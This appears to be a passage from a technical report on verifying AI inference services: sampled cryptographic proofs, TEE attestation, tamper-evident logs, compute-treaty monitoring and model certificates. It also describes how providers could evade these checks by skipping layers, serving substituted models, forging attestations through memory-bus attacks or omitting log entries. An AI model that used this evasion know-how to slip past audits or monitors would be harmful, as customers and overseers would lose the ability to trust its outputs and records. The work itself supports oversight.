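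Each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors from earlier operations don't accumulate. Song also tried checking whole layers at once. For a layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the rounding-error allowance needed to guarantee that honest work would pass was typically about 10⁸⁸ times as large as the change the layer makes, so the check would have accepted practically anything.

Small errors within the allowance might still add up to a different answer. Lim and Yong cite a result by Or Zamir, who constructed networks that behave like ordinary ones but in which small deviations at each layer can steer the final output. The provider of a closed model might commit to a network like this, and outsiders couldn't inspect the weights to check.

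Checking operations separately also created a loophole. A provider could skip a layer and record zeros for its inputs. Any matrix times zero is zero, so the recorded output would be correct. In a test that skipped every other layer this way, the provider avoided 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. Song now counts an operation as wrong if the operations it depends on are wrong, going back three steps, which raises the figure to 98.7%. The first full implementation goes back only one step.

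### Just under half can be wrong

FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three categories: computation on the prompt and other input, computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of those tokens. If at least half of a category is wrong, the probability that all 105 samples miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection, so the design can use a hashed challenge despite the retry attack.

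The guarantee doesn't apply when just under half of a category is wrong, but in practice the random draws are stricter than the guarantee. With 49% wrong, the provider would need about 2¹⁰² attempts to find a sample that misses every error, which is infeasible. With 10% wrong, it would need only about 64,000, so it could realistically get away with a smaller share of errors. Each attempt takes only a new random salt for the commitment and a new hash, not another run of the model.

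A tighter limit requires more samples. To guarantee detection when a tenth of a category is wrong, the proof needs 2,073 samples instead of 315 and takes about 6.6 times as much work. An alternative mode uses an outside challenge, as SLP should. The server sends a hash of the finished response, which the client keeps before revealing a random number. This mode keeps the limit at one half and reduces the total to 153 samples, but its guarantee is weaker, with an error of at most 2⁻²⁰ over 2³⁰ attempts.

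### What Song has measured

An honest server's proofs will fail if its results fall outside the rounding allowances, as some do with PyTorch's default settings. On long calculations, a common NVIDIA library stored partial sums in BF16, and some results for Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the allowance by a factor of up to 31. Switching to 32-bit sums and logits fixed this but reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%. With the correct settings, there were no failures in about 1.85 million blocks from five models, including models with 20 and 30 billion parameters.

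The tests of cheating used much smaller models. On Qwen3-0.6B, with six prompts and 48 generated tokens per prompt, the dependency-tracing rule marked all the computation as wrong when the provider substituted another model, used 4-bit weights, or used simulated 8-bit weights.

Proofs of complete answers also come from small models. With all 315 samples, proving a 152-token conversation with Qwen3-0.6B took 65 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as running the model. A newer version with 153 samples took about nine and a half minutes, 103 times as long as running the model. The proof was eight megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 11 seconds. For Qwen3-4B, Song proved a complete answer with only six samples, far too few for the stated guarantee. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component, used public weights, and didn't link the recorded values to the answer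 the server sent.

Checking a sample has therefore not yet brought the overhead of proving below FlashProve's. Song's ratio of 103 is relative to a server that handles one request at a time, which is an inefficient way to run a model, while FlashProve's ratios are relative to a busy server. FlashProve-Next's advantage is that customers get answers from the original model instead of an integer version of it. To limit the total overhead, Song suggests committing to every response but proving at most 1% of them.

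Recording the values also slows the server. The first version reduced throughput by 53 to 85%. A later one, tested on Qwen3-4B, reduced it by 1 to 13%, with the largest losses on long prompts and large batches.

A provider can also skip work on long texts. Attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight, so the provider can ignore many of them and keep the result within the rounding allowance. In texts of 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew which tokens to ignore could have skipped 52–55% of all computation in Qwen3-4B. Recording one more number for each attention calculation reduced this to 33–37%. Song wants each provider to publish this share for its own model. A provider might also save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt by setting the internal values of the earlier text to zero above a certain layer, with only about 4% counted as wrong. Song considers this trick too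 exotic to defend against, and hasn't measured how much it would harm the answers.

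## Hardware attestation of the code and model that ran

If cryptographic proofs require too much computation, a provider can offer evidence that requires much less, as long as its customers trust the maker of its chips. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everyone else, including the machine's operators. The chip then signs a statement, called a hardware attestation, that identifies the program it loaded.

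For a language model, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts. The operator controls everything outside it but doesn't have the encryption key. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating the company that runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the company that secures it, such as Intel, and from the customer who controls the data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both provide confidential virtual machines.

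### From startup to signature

Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. The provider starts the virtual machine, and the processor creates a new key to encrypt its memory.
2. The processor hashes the startup firmware, the core of the operating system and its settings. These hashes are the measurement.
3. The customer sends a nonce. The chip puts the nonce and the measurement in a report and signs it with its attestation key.
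4. The customer's software checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the chip maker's root certificate, which it already has. On AMD chips, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), a security processor signs with a key unique to that chip, and the chain ends at AMD's root.
5. The software compares the measurement with the expected value.

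A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip loaded some program. The customer has to get the expected measurement from somewhere other than the server, such as a public log. Someone also has to read the program's source code and confirm that building it gives the same measurement.

### Tying in the weights, input and output

The measurement covers what the machine loads at startup, but the program loads the weights from disk later. If the chip measures only the code, a provider can start the approved program and then load a 4-bit copy of the model, and the attestation report will not change.

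Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, explains its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. It builds a Merkle tree over the weights and puts the root in the startup settings, which the chip does measure. A standard part of Linux then checks every four-kilobyte block against the root as the program reads it, and returns an error if the block doesn't match. Preparing the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2 takes about 13 minutes and only has to be done once. The check makes loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but it doesn't slow down answers, because the weights are already in GPU memory by then. If the weights are private, customers learn only whether the model has changed.

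The provider could also show a genuine report from one machine and send answers from another. To prevent this, the program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE, and the chip includes the public key in its signed report. In the scheme described in Phala's *Confidential AI API*, the program signs every result with the matching secret key. The signature should cover the input as well as the output, because an operator could otherwise add a sentence about the sponsor's hotel before the question reaches the TEE. The full chain is

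maker's root → attestation key → (M, pk) → (H(x), H(y)),

where M is the measurement, including the root of the weights, pk is the program's public key, and H(x) and H(y) are the hashes of the input and output. Any system prompt or sampling setting that the operator can change after startup also has to be part of the signed record. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, linked model, input and output in this way for a small image classifier, and producing the attestation took about 6.6 milliseconds.

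Intermediaries can prevent a customer from verifying a reply. The reseller NanoGPT always rewrites the replies of one Gemma model, so they no longer match the hash in the signed receipt. The receipts come from a gateway that forwards requests to other companies' servers, and for some of those companies the gateway's record lists the GPU's attestation as "unknown". Phala warns that an entry in a receipt is only the gateway's assertion until the customer checks the evidence behind it.

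### Extending the chain to the GPU

The GPU does most of a language model's computation, and it sits outside the CPU's encrypted memory. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its H100 generation, in which the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used patents, open-source drivers and experiments to piece together how this mode works.

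NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. Software inside the confidential virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

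The customer doesn't have to repeat the GPU checks if the measured program performs them. In Tinfoil's system, the virtual machine doesn't finish starting up if the GPU fails these checks. The processor's report shows that this program ran, so verifying the report also indirectly verifies the GPU. The AI company Cohere instead has the customer's software check both the processor and the GPU, although that software relies on NVIDIA's online service to verify the GPU's evidence.

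The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but the newer Blackwell generation does. Gu and colleagues also found that the H100 system encrypts command contents but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable and changeable. An operator might use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which could partly undermine the integrity of the calculation. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Most of the firmware is closed, so outsiders can't easily check for other gaps.

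### How much slower the model runs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. The extra time comes mainly from sending commands and data between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs, so the slowdown depends heavily on the software and the workload.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a performance loss of 4 to 8% on one H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on a standard Google Cloud machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports both much better and much worse results on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing.

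| Study | Model | GPUs | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1 H100 | Various | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 100 | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 50 | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 64 | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 B200 | 1–32 | Under 1% |
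| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200s | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | 32 | 3–4% |

(Wang and colleagues report gaps of about 17 and 20% for the same two tests, because they divide by the slower speed. The table gives the share of ordinary throughput lost.)

The 39% loss occurs because, in confidential mode, standard SGLang makes the GPU wait for the encrypted copy of each new token to reach the CPU before starting the next step. An ordinary server makes this copy in the background while the GPU keeps working. The modified version does the same in confidential mode, which removes nearly all of the loss.

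Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. With vLLM and a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, one step used about 185 commands. Their combined delay added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, cutting throughput by a third with eight requests at once. Bundling the commands avoids most of this delay, and larger batches spread it over more tokens.

Some loss remains with several GPUs because they have to encrypt the data they send one another. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few percent for answers of 2,048. A company that rents a standard machine and doesn't tune its software should probably expect a loss closer to Wang and colleagues' figures than to the 1.5%.

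### What an outsider can check at Tinfoil

For each model it hosts, Tinfoil publishes a configuration file that names the server software, the machine image and the root hash of the weights. An automated process on GitHub builds the release and records its expected measurement in Sigstore, a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The customer's software gets the server's attestation report, checks it against AMD's root certificate and the log, and sends the prompt only over a connection encrypted to the key in the report.

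Customers connect first to a router, which also runs in a TEE and checks each model server before forwarding a request. The router's measured program includes a list matching each model to its GitHub repository, so Tinfoil can't point a model's name at a different repository without changing the router's measurement. But the router accepts the latest release from that repository, so Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights, and a customer who had not fixed a version would start getting answers from it. Anyone who checked the public log could see the change.

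Someone who isn't a customer can download Tinfoil's release records, rebuild the machine image byte for byte and recompute the root hash of a public model's weights. The model servers restrict incoming connections, so an outsider may have to rely on the router's check of those servers. Tinfoil also doesn't sign individual answers, so a customer can be confident about an answer when it arrives but can't later prove to anyone else what the server sent.

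*Is private inference real yet?*, an independent registry that probes attested services every day, gave Tinfoil the higher of its two grades in May 2026. The registry also records that on May 5 a customer's program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service NEAR AI, which supplied a Qwen model instead. The program detected the substitution by comparing the model's name with the one it had requested.

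### Trust in the chip maker and the machine's owner

A customer who relies on attestation has to assume that:

- the chip maker keeps its signing keys secret and certifies only genuine chips;
- the firmware of the processor and the GPU has no flaw that an attacker can exploit;
- the expected measurement belongs to a program that somebody trustworthy has examined;
- nobody with physical access has tampered with the machine.

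The last assumption is hard to rely on when the provider owns the machine, since the provider is the party the customer wants to check. In fall 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access fits a device between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail affects current Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the equipment cost less than $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, and could then sign a report for any program, even one running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a GPU attestation from a different computer. A provider with such a key could serve a cheaper model and still give customers a report that passes every check.

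The manufacturers don't regard this as a fault in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't fix the memory encryption in existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic.

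*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that needs only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor.

The proposed remedies mostly try to establish who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that a TDX report from Google Cloud doesn't show that the machine is in a Google data center. Google publishes the firmware, so someone could run it at home and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, but the hardware report then measures Microsoft's software instead of the customer's. Intel has published a standard way for a data center's owner to sign for particular processors, though the tools had not been released when the post appeared. *TEE Anchor* likewise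 proposes that an organization vouch for the machines.

These endorsements help most when the provider rents its machines, because the cloud company has little reason to risk its reputation by helping a tenant cheat. If a large AI company runs its own data centers, its signature only confirms that the party under suspicion holds the machines. Outside inspection can partly make up for this. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which comes with a report by the auditors Ernst & Young, covers the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI models on users' private data. In June 2026 Apple extended that service to Google's data centers, having previously run it only in its own.

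### The case for and against attestation

Speed is the strongest argument for attestation. Even the worst result in the table, a loss of 39%, means about 1.6 times the usual GPU time per answer, compared with at least 72 times for FlashProve. A provider can therefore attest every answer instead of a sample. It can also keep its ordinary floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long texts, so customers don't have to accept an integer version of the model. The output may not match an unprotected server's bit for bit, because some software chooses its kernels by timing them and confidential mode restricts the GPU's timers.

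Attestation also protects private inputs, which most proof systems don't hide from the provider. A hospital can send patient records to a model on a server whose operator can't read them, and a developer can run secret weights on another company's machines. Chrapek and colleagues argued in 2025 that TEEs were the only practical way to protect language models while they run, since computing on encrypted data could take 10,000 times as long.

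One objection to hardware attestation is that the customer must trust a chip maker instead of the provider. Song objects that the guarantee then depends on the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. Attestation also works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Nobody can assign a probability such as 2⁻¹⁰³ to an attestation report being false. A flawed proof system can also accept false claims, but outsiders can study its published equations and verifier in a way they can't study a chip's closed firmware.

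Attestation on rented machines is probably enough for everyday use, where the provider's main temptation is to save on computation. But a provider that stood to gain $100,000 from one false answer could easily afford the equipment for the TEE.fail attack.

### An attested program can still be wrong

Attestation identifies the program that produced the output but does not show whether that program computes f correctly. If Anthropic had run its 2025 service in TEEs, every attestation report from the software with the faulty top-k step would have matched the expected value.

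The program may also let its operator access the machine it runs on. In May 2026 the registry found that one group of models on the service RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system. The measured startup script installed a login key that the operator supplied, which gave the operator full control of the supposedly protected machine. The measurement was accurate, but a customer had to read the script to learn what it allowed.

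The measurement describes the program as it was at startup. If an attacker later exploits a bug and changes what the program does, the next report can still contain the same measurement. A faulty memory chip in the GPU could also change an answer without affecting the report.

Someone has to test the program to find out whether it computes f. Attestation makes these tests more useful because a customer can confirm that the tested program and weights are the ones now producing the outputs. If the model is open, the tester can recompute attested outputs on a separate machine with independently written software, which would expose a bug like the one in Anthropic's top-k step. If the model is closed, an outside auditor can run an agreed set of tests on the weights while they stay inside the TEE, as Tinfoil (2026) proposes.

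## Records that allow a later audit

An attestation report helps a customer who checks it when the answer arrives, but many disputes start later. In the earlier insurance example, the claimant sues two years after a language model helped decide the claim. By then the provider may have retired the model, replaced its GPUs and updated its software many times, so the court's expert can check only what somebody stored.

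### What to store

| Item | What an auditor can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the model | Whether the weights the provider hands over now are the ones it used then |
| Full input, including hidden prompts and search results | Whether the answer follows from the input, or whether someone added an instruction |
| Output, as tokens | Whether the disputed text is what the model produced |
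| Seed and sampling settings | Whether the model would have chosen these tokens, and not merely could have |
| Versions of the tokenizer, prompt template and software | Whether a mismatch comes from cheating or from an ordinary update |
| Execution contract, with batch sizes | Whether the numbers match exactly |
| Time, confirmed by an outsider | Whether the record is older than the dispute |
| Proof, attestation report or fingerprint | Anything about the calculation, if the auditor has no access to the weights |

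Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, advises recording the exact revision of the model and tokenizer, because a label such as "main" points to whatever the developer uploaded last. The serving software also matters, because in one of Verma's tests, changing only the attention software inside one serving program altered the text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

The time a record was made matters most for hardware attestation. If someone extracts a chip's signing key in 2028, they can produce a report that appears to date from 2026. A timestamp from an independent party shows that a genuine report existed before the leak.

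A provider can sometimes create a proof years after the model ran. The integer model in *Sable* always gives the same answer to the same request, so a provider that kept the weights and the complete request can prove the answer when somebody asks. A chip can't attest to what it ran two years ago, so the provider has to save the chip's attestation report when the model runs.

Some systems also need data from inside the calculation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing system for language-model services, the provider stores the logits used to choose each token and sends the customer a commitment to them with the answer. Storage takes about one kilobyte per token, or 500 gigabytes a day for a service that gives a million 500-token answers daily. The provider may delete the data after a set time if nobody has requested an audit. This works for *IMMACULATE*'s own auditor, who demands a proof as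 soon as the answer arrives, but once the data is deleted, the claimant's expert would find only the commitment.

### Describing a run and repeating it

Verma distinguishes a manifest from a replay bundle. A manifest describes the model, software, hardware and settings, so an auditor can see how the provider meant to run the request and can rerun it under similar conditions, though the output may differ. A replay bundle is meant to allow exact repetition, so it also includes the prompts, the order of requests, the contents of each batch, the state of the cache, the random states and a full copy of the software environment. Both should include the seed, but the seed doesn't control rounding.

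Exact repetition may need much less than this. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, argues that only the batch size changes while a service runs. The provider can therefore record the rest of the execution contract once and log only the batch size for each forward pass. A 500-token answer would need about 500 small whole numbers, and the insurer wouldn't have to keep other claimants' prompts.

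Cankaya has also written a program that imitates a GPU's rounding and demonstrated it on a Qwen model with four billion parameters. An auditor could use such a program when the original type of GPU is no longer available, although this version is slow. This short record assumes that the kernels add numbers in a fixed order. It may also be too short for servers that reuse stored work from earlier requests, since *Vosti* found that such reuse can change the logits.

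### Making changes to the log visible

A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it unnoticed. The simplest protection is a hash chain, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates in a small program:

1. The program hashes the first entry together with a fixed starting word.
2. It hashes each later entry eᵢ together with the hash before it, so that hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁).
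3. An auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning and notes the first hash that doesn't match.

If the provider edits entry 500 without changing the hashes, the hashes will no longer match at that entry. But a provider that holds the whole log can also recalculate the hashes from that entry onward, or delete the most recent entries, and the chain will still be consistent. To detect this, someone else has to keep a copy of a recent hash.

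Checking one entry against that copy can mean recalculating every hash in between. A Merkle tree with the log entries as its leaves avoids this work. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, just as it shows that a block belongs to the committed weights. A tree with 20 levels above its leaves can hold 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that the provider has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the log has three entries on Monday, with the root

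c₃ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃).

On Tuesday the provider adds a fourth entry, and the root becomes

c₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

The provider sends h₁₂, h₃ and h₄, and the auditor uses them to rebuild both roots. If the provider had changed the second entry overnight, Tuesday's tree would contain a different h₁₂, and no set of three hashes would give both roots. For large logs, these proofs are about as short as inclusion proofs.

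Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses both kinds of proof at very large scale. Such logs need few computing resources. The pipeline in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) handled more than 130,000 entries a second and used less than five megabytes of memory for a log of 100,000 entries.

The provider could still keep two logs and show one root to the auditor and another to its customers. To prevent this, customers and auditors need to compare roots or get them from an independent party. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but relies on Amazon to run the system, so it is little help to a customer in a dispute with Amazon.

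### Answers that never reach the log

A log's completeness is harder to establish than its integrity. Suppose a provider gives a million answers, logs 999,900 of them and attaches a valid proof to each logged answer. Every cryptographic proof, inclusion proof and consistency proof will pass, but none will show that 100 answers are missing.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in logs of an AI agent's actions. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The paper also proves that signatures and hash chains can't support a claim that no violation took place, because the entries look the same whether no violation happened or the audited party left it out. One authentic record of a forbidden action can refute such a claim,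 but supporting it requires independent records that would have captured any violation.

Customers can supply some of these records. The provider signs a receipt containing the hashes of the request and the answer, and the customer keeps it. If the log has no matching entry, the receipt proves that the provider left one out. If 5% of customers check their receipts against the log, and the provider can't tell which ones, then a provider that leaves out 100 customers' answers at random has about a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, compared with 95% if it leaves out only one.

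A receipt can go missing as well. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an AI agent's request signs a receipt and puts it in a public log for the agent's owner. The owner can verify each receipt that the log returns, but can't tell whether the log has held some back. The paper offers three remedies:

- The log's operator signs a statement that the list is complete up to a certain entry, which becomes evidence against the operator if another receipt turns up.
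- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it.
- The service sends each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding one would require all of them to cooperate.

A gateway run by another company can count the requests sent to the provider. If it counted 1,000,000 and the provider's log has 999,900 entries, an auditor can tell that requests are missing even if no customer kept a receipt. The provider could hide that gap by inventing a hundred entries, so the gateway should also record a hash of each request. Neither receipts nor gateways cover requests that the provider makes for itself. If an AI company secretly used its own model for something it had promised not to do, no customer would have a receipt, and the requests wouldn't go through the gateway.

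### Accounting for everything a machine does

Cankaya's working paper deals with this harder case. Two rival states have agreed to limit their use of AI, and neither trusts the other's chips, software or inspectors. The hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. The proposed system works as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic between a group of servers and the outside, and hash it. They don't distinguish prompts from other data.
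2. Both states receive the hashes. The state that owns the servers keeps the traffic itself, along with a manifest that matches hashes to requests.
3. The other state later picks hashes at random.
4. The owner takes the matching data to a sealed area inside its own data center. At least three computers there re-run the requests, one trusted by each state and one by a third party.
5. The computers release a short verdict if they all agree.

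An owner that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check immediately. If the re-run gives a different output, the states investigate, because faulty equipment could also be the cause. If 3,000 random checks find no failures, the other state can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however much traffic there was.

The owner doesn't choose what the taps record, so it can't leave out a request that crosses the network. In principle, the states should also be able to explain all outgoing traffic by re-running the work on the incoming traffic. Any outgoing data they can't explain might come from a hidden job.

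A hidden job could also sit in memory and send nothing for weeks. To rule this out, the other state can fill a machine's memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it under a deadline. A server that had kept space for a secret program would have to fetch some pieces from another server, which takes one or two microseconds, while reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, so the states couldn't do this constantly.

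A further check would compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. If the chips could have produced ten billion tokens in a day and the manifest lists six billion, the owner would have to explain the other four billion. Cankaya's draft covers this step only briefly and leaves it to unpublished work by others.

Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would find its mistakes. No one has yet shown that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Taps also provide no information about a data center that a state has kept secret. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but the system also needs guards, cameras and shielding against radio signals. Such a system may be reasonable for a treaty. Receipts and an independent gateway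 are more realistic for an insurer's customers, though they can't rule out omissions.

### What an auditor may see

To replay the insurer's request, the court's expert needs the provider's weights and the claimant's private details. The provider's own auditors may have access to both, but Verma and colleagues (a different Verma) report that outsiders don't see internal audits as independent or credible. This is partly because companies rarely share the results. An outside auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the provider's premises, or use a TEE or a sealed area like Cankaya's, which releases only the verdict.

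Privacy rules may also require the provider to delete the claimant's details. A tamper-evident log allows this if each entry holds a salted hash of the prompt. After the provider destroys the prompt and the salt, the auditor can still verify the tree and see that a request existed, but can no longer examine the request. A dishonest provider could use this to delete embarrassing requests, so the log should also record who asked for each deletion and why. Under Cankaya's rules, missing data means failure, so the two states would have to agree in advance on how to treat lawful deletions.

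A zero-knowledge audit answers a question about secret data without revealing the data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe an early system called ZkAudit:

1. The provider commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. A public source of randomness sets the order of the data.
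2. The auditor sends a function F of the data and weights. For example, F might test whether the training data includes a certain copyrighted book.
3. The provider calculates F and returns the result, with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed data and weights.

An audit with ZkAudit cost as little as $10 for a small recommendation model and $108 for an image classifier, and checking each proof took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers estimated that another method, in which several parties compute jointly on hidden data, could cost $450,000 in network fees alone for a small image model. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect data manipulated before the provider committed to it.

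The same approach could work on a log of answers. F might count the claims the insurer rejected without a human review, and the auditor would learn the number without reading any files. The proof would cover only the entries in the committed log, so it wouldn't reveal omissions. The insurer and the auditor would also have to agree on F, because some functions would disclose private data, such as one that returned a claimant's file. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge audits suit occasional requests, while proofs of random samples work better for a constant stream of data.

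The cost of proving inference is becoming less of an obstacle. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using TEEs to check how a model judged grant applications, because in April 2026 zero-knowledge proofs seemed far too expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, *Sable* could prove a request to a model of that size for a few cents, which almost any court could afford for a single contested decision, but it did not keep the weights secret.

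### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or grading exams. The text of its three main rules on logs is in the European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26*, and in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

- Article 12 requires that a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.
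- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, meaning the organizations that use the system.

None of these duties applies yet. The amendments that postponed them entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their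 design changes.

The logs are mainly for officials. Article 21 of the EU AI Act gives a competent authority access to them on reasoned request. Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and training data where they need it, but they can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess the system and other tests have proved insufficient. Neither article mentions the weights or gives access to a rejected job applicant or an independent researcher.

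Even an outsider who obtained such a log probably couldn't use it to check y = f(m, x). The log might show that a hiring system ran at 10:42 and gave the applicant a low score. But the three articles don't require a commitment to the weights, the seed or the execution contract, and they don't specifically require the log to include the input, except for biometric identification. They also don't require a hash chain or any other evidence that the log is complete. Article 12 sets only a minimum, so a provider that wants to use its logs to settle a dispute can add all of these.

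## Certificates and the model that actually answers

Logs and proofs can show what a medical chatbot answered, but not whether it is good at calculating doses. For that, a patient relies on a certifier who tested the chatbot, and on a way to link the certificate to the model that answered.

### What a certificate has to name

"This chatbot passed our safety evaluation" gives a patient's software nothing to check. A useful certificate needs at least six items.

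| Item | Example for the chatbot | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Committed model | The Merkle root of the weights | The provider serves a cheaper model under the same name |
| Execution contract and other settings | Number format, serving software, system prompt, reasoning mode | The same weights behave differently from the way they did in the test |
| Requirement | At least 98% of doses correct, for adults and for children | Nobody knows what the chatbot passed |
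| Test evidence | Hashes of the questions and the scoring program, with the results | Nobody can repeat or question the test |
| Issuer | The certifier's signature, and who paid for the test | The provider may have certified itself |
| Conditions for lapsing | An expiry date and a list of changes that require a new test | The certificate outlives the system it describes |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes that a government agency sign a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and put the list in a public log when it adopts its policy, before using the model. The agency then can't quietly change the approved setup after someone complains.

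A provider's settings can affect a model's behavior as much as the weights do. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding assistants, whose providers can change the system prompt, sampling settings or reasoning mode while keeping the same model. They listed nine configurations of Qwen3.5-27B that an honest provider might use. Three of these changed the assistant's behavior more than three alterations of the weights did, including a 4-bit copy and a version that no longer refused requests. When the researchers compared honest services only with the default configuration, their test wrongly flagged 68.6% of them. Comparing them with all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4%.

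Lu and colleagues make the list of permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. A certificate needs such a list too, and the certifier has to test every configuration on it, because a dosage test run with reasoning on is weak evidence about the same weights with reasoning off.

### Linking the test to the answer

To rely on a certificate, a patient needs evidence for two claims about the same commitment c and the same execution contract e:

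- The model behind c, run under e, met the requirement when the certifier tested it.
- The model behind c, run under e, produced this answer from this prompt.

A provider's own performance report supports neither claim. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that such reports are self-declared and do not let outsiders confirm which model the provider used.

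Outsiders can rarely confirm on their own that a certified model produced a given answer. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews defenses against dishonest providers. A customer can run only one of them without the provider's help, the two-sample test by Gao and colleagues, and it requires the model's weights. *Beyond Training* names signatures from Anthropic and Google as the closest products to a signed record for each answer, but these cover a model's internal reasoning, not the whole path from prompt to answer.

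### Proving a benchmark result

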